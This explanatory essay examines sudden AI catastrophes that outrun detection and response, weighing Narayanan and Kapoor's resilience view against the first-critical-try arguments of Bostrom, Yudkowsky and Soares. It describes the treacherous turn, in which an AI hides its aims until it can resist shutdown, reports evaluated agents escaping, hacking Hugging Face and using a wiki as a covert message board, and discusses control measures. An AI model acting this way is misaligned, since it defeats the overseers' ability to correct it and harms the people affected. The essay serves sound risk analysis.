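# Sudden and one-time catastrophes: where detecting and responding to AI harms stops working

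## How the test works and which harms it cannot time

In the study of AI risk, a sudden catastrophe is a harm that reaches its full size before anyone can respond to it. Examples would be a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity all at once, or a takeover by AI systems that nobody can afterwards switch off. Many harms from AI arrive more slowly. Fraud with cloned voices grows case by case, so banks, police and lawmakers can watch it grow and change their rules in response. Much AI policy relies on somebody noticing a harm, an institution deciding what to do about it, and the remedy taking hold before the damage becomes intolerable. This approach fails when there is nothing to notice until the harm is over.

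### The test as a formula

Responding after the fact takes time in three places. Somebody has to detect the harm, somebody has to decide on a remedy, and somebody has to carry the remedy out. Against the sum of these stands the escalation time, which is the time from the first observable harm to a level of harm that people judge intolerable. The response can work only if

detection time + decision time + response time < escalation time.

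This is the detection-versus-escalation test, which checks whether the right remedy would come in time. Passing it does not guarantee success, since the remedy chosen may be the wrong one.

Computer security has used a similar rule for decades. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) traces it to Winn Schwartau, who introduced it informally in 1999 as time-based security. Protection time (P) is how long an attacker needs to succeed, detection time (D) is how long the defender needs to discover the attack, and reaction time (R) is how long the defender then needs to restore a safe state. Schwartau considers a defence sound when P > D + R. His formula includes decision time in reaction time, which matters little when a company resets its own server. But a government may take longer to decide whether to shut down a widely used AI service than to shut it down, so decision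 time needs its own term.

Suppose a growing harm causes losses that start at 1 unit and double every 10 days, so that after t days they stand at 2^(t/10) units. The authorities notice when losses reach 30 units, on about day 49, and losses become intolerable at 1,000 units, on about day 100. That leaves about 51 days to decide and act. If the authorities take 20 days to decide and 25 to act, the remedy takes hold on day 94, with losses at about 680 units, and they pass the test. If they deliberate for one more week, the remedy takes hold on day 101, and they fail.

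The time left after detection equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the noticed level and the intolerable one. Noticing the harm at 15 units instead of 30 therefore adds only one doubling, or 10 days. The speed of growth matters far more. A harm that doubled every day would leave five days, and one that doubled every ten minutes would leave 51 minutes, which is clearly too short for a committee to respond. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, contrasts traditional industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions, which could spread through connected networks in minutes. This claim about AI is a conjecture, not a measurement.

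An escalation time too short for people to respond may still be long enough for a machine. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects that some incidents could escalate faster than people can decide how to respond. For accidental incidents, he proposes circuit-breakers that engineers install in advance and that act automatically, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. So even when the escalation time is very short, a faster response may solve the problem.

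Now suppose that attackers prepare for 200 days without harming anybody, and then cause all 1,000 units of damage at once on day 200. The first observable harm and the intolerable harm occur at the same moment, so the escalation time is zero. Detection, decision and response always take some time, so even a team that responds a thousand times faster still fails. Starting the clock during the 200 days of preparation would change the result, provided that somebody could see the preparations.

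Even a small, familiar harm such as an ordinary data breach can be over before its victim knows of it. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports up to 2016. Only 150 of them had an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days, and defenders had found about 72 percent of the breaches within that time. The shortest discovery took 10 hours. Five entries gave an exact figure for how long the thieves took to remove the data. Four of these also had a usable discovery time, and in all four the victim found out after the data was gone: on day 10 for a theft that took 7 days, on day 15 for one that took 2, after a month for one that took two weeks, and after a year for one that took two months. These are only four cases from a decade ago, which somebody chose to report in that much detail,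 so they show that this happens but not how often.

### Three harms that break the test

A **single blow** is a harm that arrives almost whole in one event and then stops, leaving the survivors free to respond. Schwartau's example is a robbery at a jewellery shop whose only defences are its alarm and the police. The robbers smash an unprotected window and plan to be gone in two minutes. By his count, the operator needs 20 seconds to analyse the call and another 20 to contact a patrol car, which takes between one and four minutes to arrive. If detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, the robbers leave one second before the police arrive. Nobody is slow or inattentive, and afterwards the owner can call the insurer and the police can look for the robbers. The escalation time is missing because the loss was complete almost as soon as it began.

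The nearest counterpart among AI risks is an attack on critical infrastructure by a small group with help from AI systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) works through such an attack as one of its cases. Few real attacks would fit the definition exactly. A blackout does some of its damage in the first minute and more over the following weeks, when repair crews can still make a difference. The later harm may therefore pass the test even though the initial harm fails it.

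In a **threshold crossing**, a slow or invisible build-up ends in an abrupt change of state. Suppose someone adds one book a week to a shelf for two years. The shelf stays level while the bracket works loose inside the wall, until one more book brings everything down. The owner had enough time to act but no signal of the problem, so the detection time lasted until the collapse. Unlike with a robbery, removing the last book does not put the shelf back up.

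*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) illustrates the dilemma this creates for a regulator with the example of an automated trading tool that many firms use and that contains a vulnerability. Early intervention could prevent the harm but must rely on limited information. By the time the information is good, intervention may no longer be effective. Bernardi and his co-authors describe a different build-up, in which institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems because each handover looks efficient. Nobody intends harm, and as the systems' work becomes harder for people to check, the institutions come to rely on AI auditors as well. It is uncertain whether this process would end in a sudden change or just keep getting worse. If it gets visibly worse without a sudden change, the ordinary test applies to it.

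**Seizure of control.** In a seizure of control, people or AI systems take the power that others would need to resist or reverse it. For example, someone who steals an email account can change the password and replace the recovery phone number with his own. The owner may get an alert within a minute and know exactly what to do, but every step requires access to the account. Unless an outside party, such as the email company, can step in, the response time is infinite. A seizure could take months in full view and still fail the test if it left nobody able to act.

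Better staffing can fix the problem of an absent responder, but not of one who has been removed. Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight to Rome in February 2014. He told ground control what he had done, so detection took almost no time. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02. The reaction time was very long but finite. A night shift would have fixed it, but would not have helped if the hijacker had also controlled the air force.

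The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher bases his framework on the difference between those two outcomes. If regaining control is extremely costly, the response time is long and a containment plan makes sense. If it is impossible, he thinks a response plan is useless and only prevention can help.

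One event can combine these harms. An attack that destroyed a government's communications in an hour would be a single blow. If the attackers then governed in its place, it would also be a seizure of control.

### What resilience can do without detection

Resilience, in the broad sense, is a society's capacity to withstand, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same four functions and describes adapting as reducing the damage from the next shock. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt, which they describe as a cycle of identifying risks, identifying possible responses, and carrying out the chosen ones and measuring the results. They include adapting before a harm occurs as well as after it, but warn that some risks threaten permanent damage if they run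 unchecked even temporarily. A reader who thinks of adaptation only as a reaction to harm will mistake a failed test for a failure of resilience.

Resilience in the broad sense has two parts that behave very differently under the test. Adaptive response begins only once somebody has noticed a harm, and includes measures such as tracing the contacts of infected people, recalling a product or passing an emergency law. Standing defences limit damage whether or not anyone has noticed it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, compares AI incidents to fires. Some start small and spread, while others start big, such as a factory that goes up in flames at once. He looks for policies that would act as firebreaks and others that would enable firefighting. Firebreaks are a standing defence because they work even when nobody has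 noticed the fire, whereas firefighters have to be called first.

The measures that Bengio and colleagues list against cyberattacks can be sorted in the same way. Dividing a network into segments is a standing defence, because the barriers between segments work whether or not the operator knows of an intrusion. An offline backup survives an attack that nobody saw, though someone must later notice the loss and restore the data. Automatic shutdown is a borderline case. It needs no human attention or decision, but a sensor has to detect something, so it would miss a harm that gives no signal.

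*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by time horizon, so its terms can be misleading here. It separates coping capacity, meaning the resources for the immediate aftermath of a shock, from adaptive capacity, meaning policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term. Much of its adaptive capacity, such as protecting critical infrastructure, would count as standing defence in this report. Its coping capacity includes both emergency services and stockpiles of medicine, which this report puts in different groups.

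Failing the test defeats adaptive response in the specific sense that no reaction can any longer keep the harm below the intolerable level. The prepared attack, for example, causes 1,000 units of damage on day 200. If the system under attack consisted of ten separate parts and the attackers could reach only one, the damage would be 100 units. Detection would be no faster and the escalation time no longer, but the harm would never reach the level at which the test starts to matter. This works only if the parts are actually separate. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, one attack reaches them all and the damage is again 1,000 units.

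Standing defences can also give responders more time, even though they don't detect or respond to anything themselves. In Schwartau's shop, the unprotected window gave a protection time, P, of zero. Glass that took three minutes to break would raise P to 180 seconds. The alarm and the police need 121 seconds, so the police would arrive before the robbers got through the glass.

Bengio and colleagues report that there is little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures would work against harms from AI. Their examples come from earlier harms that did not involve AI.

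Nonproliferation, another type of policy, means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet gives as examples export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These measures leave the terms of the test unchanged and are meant to prevent attacks from starting, by keeping the means away from people who would use them.

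### Three views on what follows

The disagreement is over how far to rely on each of these approaches when the test fails. The Knight essay makes resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk, and its definition of resilience, taken from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, includes sudden shocks.

Others hold that a decisive failure would leave nobody able to learn from it, so prevention has to succeed the first time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states the condition this argument depends on, that humanity has to survive an emergency before it can change how it governs AI.

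The remaining view is that prevention, response and recovery should be used together because any one of them may fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult.

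## The case that resilience also covers sudden shocks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They defended it in a second essay for the institute in May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a society gets through sudden shocks by hardening the targets of attacks, and that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would leave society worse prepared.

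### What counts as a shock

Narayanan and Kapoor take their framework from Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. In their 2025 Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because it is hard to establish the risks before people use the technology. Liability does better, but it may be unclear who or what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may hold back useful development, which leaves resilience as the remaining option.

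They then define resilience as acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. This moves resilience partly out of the "after" column, and it means resilience includes standing defences.

The argument covers two kinds of shock. Offensive capability may jump, for instance when a new model turns out to help bioterrorists. Or an existing capability may suddenly spread because a company publishes a model's trained weights or thieves steal them. Neither event hurts anyone by itself. After a shock, resilience has to make harm less likely and reduce the severity of any harm that still occurs.

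A shock in this sense comes before the harm, unlike a single blow, which is the harm itself. Suppose thieves publish a company's model on a Monday, and three weeks later a gang uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital has had three weeks to prepare, even if the attack takes ten minutes. If the thieves keep the model to themselves, the hospital has no warning and only its existing defences.

The best evidence that societies can absorb shocks of this kind comes from computer security. In the 2026 Knight reply, Narayanan and Kapoor recall how worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at issuing fixes. The defence did not rely on restricting access to computers or the internet. Tools that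 find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they have become central to defence because defenders can use them too and have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful. For a brief period attackers had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. But the sites came back, and their owners could work out what had gone wrong. So this history is good evidence only about shocks that leave the defenders in place.

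### Why they doubt a decisive AI failure

The worms were tools of human attackers, so they differ from a decisive failure of AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for not building policy around that kind of failure.

The case begins with how organisations adopt technology. They give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. A system that takes its instructions too literally will fail at that earlier stage, and its owner will switch it off and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. The 2025 Knight essay applies this reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Long before that could happen, somebody would have sent a similar robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it might have broken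 traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips.

Some evidence suggests that organisations are this cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took over twenty years to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand.

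Another of their examples supports the opposite view. Epic, a health software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which improved its test results but cannot help find patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet. Hospitals discovered the problem only once they were using the tool.

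An AI system that hid its aims until it had enough power to act on them would also do well in tests, but for the wrong reason. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and testing for it is a standard part of safety evaluation. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings, and progress in AI helps them detect deception as well as helping systems deceive. If they still miss it, there are other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the value of examining a system's internal workings depends on its design and on investment in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

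How reassuring this is depends on how often inspection succeeds, and they have since been rather pessimistic about that. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the forecasters behind a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that on the current path AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. If so, most of the protection has to come from defences that still work when detection fails.

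The case for those defences starts from misuse. Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick an employee of a large company. He has it search social media for employees who have posted personal details, then write one of them a persuasive email. Each request is harmless on its own, and a model that only writes the email cannot distinguish fraud from marketing. Training it to refuse would block honest users or miss the criminal. The 2025 Knight essay therefore puts the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack arrives. For email fraud, these are spam filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they are order screening and controls on buying materials.

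Most of these defences work the same way against any attacker. A filter that blocks a fraudulent email will block it whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system sent it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that hardening infrastructure against misuse also protects against misalignment. This is their strongest argument that resilience covers sudden harm, because hardened systems are in place before an attack begins.

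But filters and other defenses against outsiders don't protect a company from an AI system that it uses itself, which already has whatever passwords and permissions its job requires. For this case, Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving each system only the access its task needs, a principle called "least privilege", and making its actions reversible. These measures work only if somebody has set the limits correctly in advance.

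Finally, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero and that further observation or research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, that risk is not speculative, because no measurement made today will reveal how the decade unfolds.

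They conclude that governments should try to reduce the uncertainty, and should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. This seems sensible, but a speculative risk can still be large. The 2 percent figure gave astronomers good reason to keep measuring, and they had seven years to do it. With misalignment, no one knows how much time there is. Research can settle the matter in time, as it did with the asteroid, if small failures come first, but not if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself.

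### Whether restriction makes a shock larger

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation is unnecessary and would make shocks larger. They argue that it would reduce the number of suppliers, so more applications would run on the same model and a flaw in that model would expose all of them at once. Worms in the 2000s did so much damage partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Nonproliferation would also make the whole defence depend on a single chokepoint. If somebody leaked the weights, or a technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, everything the restriction had held back would arrive at once. In the 2026 Knight reply, they compare this to a dam that eventually breaks.

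A simple calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose the offensive power of the best AI models grows by one unit a month. If everyone can use each new model immediately, attackers gain one unit every month, and defenders have a month to adjust before the next gain. Suppose also that damage equals the square of the jump, because a larger jump exposes more systems at once while the number of repair crews stays the same. Over two years, 24 jumps of one unit cause 24 units of damage. If a restriction holds for two years and then collapses, one jump of 24 units causes 576 units of damage.

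This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If damage rose only in proportion to the jump, the total would be 24 either way. The 576 figure also depends on defenders doing nothing for two years. If they had used that time to neutralise 20 of the 24 units, the remaining jump of four would do 16 units of damage, less than under immediate release.

So a delay can also serve as warning time. A defender who learns of a capability when it first appears in a laboratory can start work before any criminal has it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They think that evaluating models before release, if done well, could help defenders by giving them more time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. But they object that the time is short, because the best models are ahead of publicly available ones by "at most a few months". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances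 Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a similar conclusion from a June 2026 warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users.

A short gap weakens both the case for restriction and the comparison with a dam. If open models always trail by three months, attackers still gain one unit a month, and the gap doesn't grow. Even if a leak closed the whole gap overnight, attackers would gain three units at once and the damage would be nine, compared with three if the same growth came in monthly steps. A jump of 24 units requires a restriction that has worked for two years.

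Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments must choose between two bad policies. Mild restrictions gain a few months. Severe ones, with bans on open weights and licences even for models that people use through a company's servers, might work for longer, but they would be far more expensive, restrict liberty far more, and do more damage when they failed. That describes the choice fairly, but it means the dam analogy counts only against severe and lasting restriction. It does not count against holding a model back for three months while defenders look for the flaws that it could exploit.

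Three months would help some defenders much more than others. A software company that can repair a flaw in six weeks would finish with time to spare, but a hospital that needed two years to replace its old machines would have done only an eighth of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended.

They also describe American resilience policy so far as underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They see this difficulty as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, but it also weakens their plan against sudden harms, since a defence that nobody has built yet cannot limit the damage from an attack next month.

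### What they concede about more powerful AI

Some measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour would be dangerous if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. They think most resilience policies, such as early-warning systems, research funding and protection for whistleblowers, will help whatever AI becomes. Others would help only if AI is a normal technology. These include promoting competition, releasing open models and making AI widely available for defence, all of which might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In their 2025 Knight essay, they recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

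Changing course, however, is a response after the fact, so the detection-versus-escalation test applies to it. Somebody has to notice in time that AI has stopped behaving like a normal technology. By then, people worldwide may have downloaded the open models, and no government can recall those copies.

Kapoor and colleagues make a larger concession in the joint statement of November 2025. They agree that it would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if AI capabilities improved rapidly in secret, because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. An outside government would not detect the change until the developer revealed it or somebody leaked it. As a remedy, they propose that companies quickly share information about capabilities and safety incidents with the public.

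Both sides also agree that nobody should give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned, and that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. These measures are meant to stop a disaster from starting, so even the defenders of resilience rely on some prevention.

The signatories still disagree about how long these controls would last. The forecasters expect them to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman, and therefore think it essential to solve alignment first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the lack of real-world data, to prevent a rapid leap to such systems. But in an earlier post, which the joint statement quotes, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over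 the work of building better ones.

### What they changed after the summer of 2026

After AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, Narayanan and Kapoor reassessed their view in a September 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

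These admissions weaken the argument about earning trust, which depends on the assumption that the danger begins when somebody gives an AI system an important job. The OpenAI agents had no such job and were still taking the tests meant to show whether they could be trusted.

In 2025 they wrote that, in cybersecurity, advances in finding software flaws automatically tend to favour defenders, but they now think it plausible that more capable agents will change that. They also put more emphasis on control, meaning security measures around an AI system, as opposed to alignment, which changes the system itself. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that these methods will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in them.

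They claim one success for what they call the continuity hypothesis, under which dangerous behaviour should become visible while it is still minor. They think the incidents support this, because the agents' behaviour became public when they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If the hypothesis holds, small failures will come first, and society can reduce its uncertainty about misalignment in time.

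The incidents fit the hypothesis but support it only weakly. We know only about agents that left traces, so the known cases will make agents look clumsier than they are. Some traces also took a long time to find. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, researchers discovered only months later that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki page as a message board since May.

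### Which sudden harms the arguments reach

Only the arguments about downstream defences apply to a one-time attack by humans. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the 2026 Knight reply that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. The attacker also does not have to earn anyone's trust, and inspecting the model for deception will not reveal what the attacker intends to do with it.

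Narayanan and Kapoor have a different argument about threshold crossings. *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, summarises one from 2025 with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Narayanan explained why to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in July 2026, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He called existential threats a valid worry, but he thinks so many bottlenecks lie between a new capability and its effects that the effects will take decades.

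This claim is about thresholds in what AI can do. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions handing over one decision after another, which is an example of a threshold in how far society depends on AI. Slow adoption does not protect against that kind of threshold. Institutions give a system more responsibility when it does well, so their dependence grows with every success. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a natural check on this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That check should work as long as the errors are visible and the firm that makes them bears the cost. It would not work if each firm did well individually while all of them came to depend on the same few systems.

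Seizure of control is the hardest case for them, because their argument about trust concerns power that people choose to grant. Decentralisation is a better answer. In the 2025 Knight essay, they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. If many independent bodies hold power, the others can still respond when one is captured. They think nonproliferation concentrates power, because developers who try to keep control of safety decisions end up giving AI systems more autonomy and more access to data and resources.

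Decentralisation protects less well if many of the independent bodies use the same AI model. The 2025 essay also leaves out the armed forces, an obvious means of seizing a state. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own deeper analysis. By September 2026, AI as Normal Technology had listed military AI and biological risks among the specific dangers that call for investment in defences.

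## The case that a decisive failure leaves no second try

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn from small AI failures before a large one can happen. Their opponents think nobody will be able to learn from the failure that matters most. This argument is older than today's AI systems and began as a point about human extinction in general.

### Why some risks rule out trial and error

People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by living through many of them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks, which he defined as threats that could annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such a disaster leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, so he called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning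 from experience "unworkable". People have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them, even though nobody has ever seen one happen.

Bostrom considers the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk. Some people at the time worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because people can only act on what they know at the time. Astronomers could measure the path of the asteroid YR4 from a safe distance. Setting off the bomb would also have settled the question, but if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to use the answer.

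Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and also any seizure of control that could never be reversed, even if everyone survived it. A single catastrophe, however terrible, does not qualify if the survivors could rebuild and change their rules, so he classes even a conventional world war as an "endurable" risk.

Bostrom restated the argument in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*. People have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", he wrote, and few institutions can do this. Clumsy attempts could easily backfire and increase existential risk overall, for example if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. So his argument is a reason not to wait for the catastrophe, but it does not show that any particular precaution is good.

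The argument also has a gap, because people may be able to learn from a milder version of an existential catastrophe even though nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself. Bostrom himself notes that impacts by small meteors help us estimate the chance of a large one. If AI systems fail in small ways first, as Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis predicts, trial and error can still work. The rest of the case is about why AI might not give such warnings.

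### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the main reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose developers test an AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. A sufficiently intelligent AI with harmful aims has the same reason to behave well as one with good aims, because good behaviour gets it released. The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's name for the moment when such an AI becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. He imagined a history in which early systems cause accidents, developers make them more intelligent, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and all their evidence supports this until the treacherous turn.

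The argument applies whether or not an AI has feelings or desires. In a 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "caring about outcomes" to mean only that a system steers events towards a narrow range of results, over long periods and around obstacles. He expects AI systems to do this because companies are trying to build ones that can. He also expects the results to differ from what the developers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up liking ice cream when it is frozen and not when it has melted.

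The core argument then has four steps:

1. An AI system pursues aims that its developers would reject, and it can plan.
2. It can predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if they discovered those aims.
3. While it is too weak to win, visible harm would cost it its chance of winning later, so it causes none.
4. When it is strong enough to win, it acts, and nobody can correct it afterwards.

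If all four steps hold, the first observable harm is also the decisive one, so the escalation time is zero. If the cause were an accident, this would be bad luck, and another accident of the same kind might give some warning. A strategic adversary deliberately acts at a moment when there is no warning, so it defeats the detection-versus-escalation test.

A record without incidents is weak evidence of safety if a misaligned system might wait before acting. A company might give a new system an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy, a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and patient. Suppose a careless system has a 90 percent chance of revealing itself within a year, and the other two kinds never would. After a year without incidents, the chance that the system is careless falls to about 1 percent. The chance that it is patient rises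 slightly, to 11 percent, and more years without incidents would hardly change it.

The total chance of misalignment has fallen from 20 to 12 percent, but the company has ruled out only the kind of system that it could have caught anyway. How much this matters depends on the 10 percent it started with, and the company cannot get that number from a record of good behaviour. It would need other evidence, such as from examining how the system works inside.

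### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thought researchers would solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts, as they have solved other hard problems. But they cannot train an AI by letting it kill its operators and then correcting it, so they have to train it under safe conditions and hope that the training carries over to dangerous ones.

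Soares explains why good behaviour in a test might not carry over. Before making Bob the dictator of a country, you could make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the town's residents can still beat him up or deny him the job. Once he commands the army, he has options he lacked during the test, and his behaviour in the town is weak evidence of whether he will use them.

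Developers could try to build a more convincing test, in which the AI has every reason to believe that it holds power. Soares replies that they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the simulated situation resembled the real one in the right way. That theory would face its first real test when the AI actually had power. Newton's mechanics, for example, made excellent predictions for everything people could observe at the time, but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

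This argument is persuasive about the limits of testing, but it doesn't show that the theory will fail. Soares adds that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, and he takes this as a reason to give the first powerful AI the smallest task that would suffice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed what counts as a first critical try.

Soares's other two obstacles are reasons to expect people to reach this point unprepared. One is that understanding an AI well enough to align it also shows how to make it more capable, and he guesses that the capability gains will come first. The other is that regulators, without a science of how these systems think, will not be able to tell real solutions from false ones or judge which company can safely go ahead. He expects one company to point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another to report that its AI cannot yet deceive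 people, and a third to plan on having AI systems report each other.

Soares offers these as expectations, with no experiment behind them. A commenter on his essay objected that engineers often learn control by building more capable machines. The Wright brothers built a series of gliders rather than solving steering in theory before they flew. They found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data. This is a good objection to the claim that alignment research will always lag behind, but it doesn't answer the point about the first critical try, because the Wrights could repair a glider after a bad landing and try again.

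In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot go and fix the probe after launch. Space agencies have lost many probes this way and then built better ones.

### Progress that is continuous but too steep

A treacherous turn may not require a sudden leap in ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will happen. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their 2025 Knight essay, does not rely on one. The Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI systems to take over more and more of AI research, so that progress speeds up without sudden jumps. The reply compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody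 would want to ski down.

AI capability may grow smoothly and still outpace a government's response. Suppose the first alarming failure comes when AI systems are four doublings short of being able to take over, and a government needs 18 months to respond with an enforceable rule. If capability doubles every six months, the government has two years, which is enough. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the government has only about 11 months, and more than half of that is gone after the first doubling. Officials who extrapolated from that first doubling would think they had plenty of time.

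These numbers are invented, and the two sides disagree about whether the curve will steepen at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point to obstacles outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project answers that the obstacles are weakest inside AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and adopt their own newest models immediately. It thinks that the most aggressive users will determine the pace, and that hospitals' caution about sepsis prediction is therefore the wrong evidence. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it.

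That figure shows fast adoption, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision herself, so the figure is weaker evidence of how quickly people will give AI systems power. The point about AI companies is stronger, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly conceded it in their September 2026 reassessment.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that defences built against criminals would stop a superintelligent AI. It agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level, but mainly for buying time to find something better. In its reply, it borrows computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password is enough to stop any attacker except Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Intelligence services therefore also check whether their own agents are loyal, which an ordinary company doesn't need to do with its spam filter.

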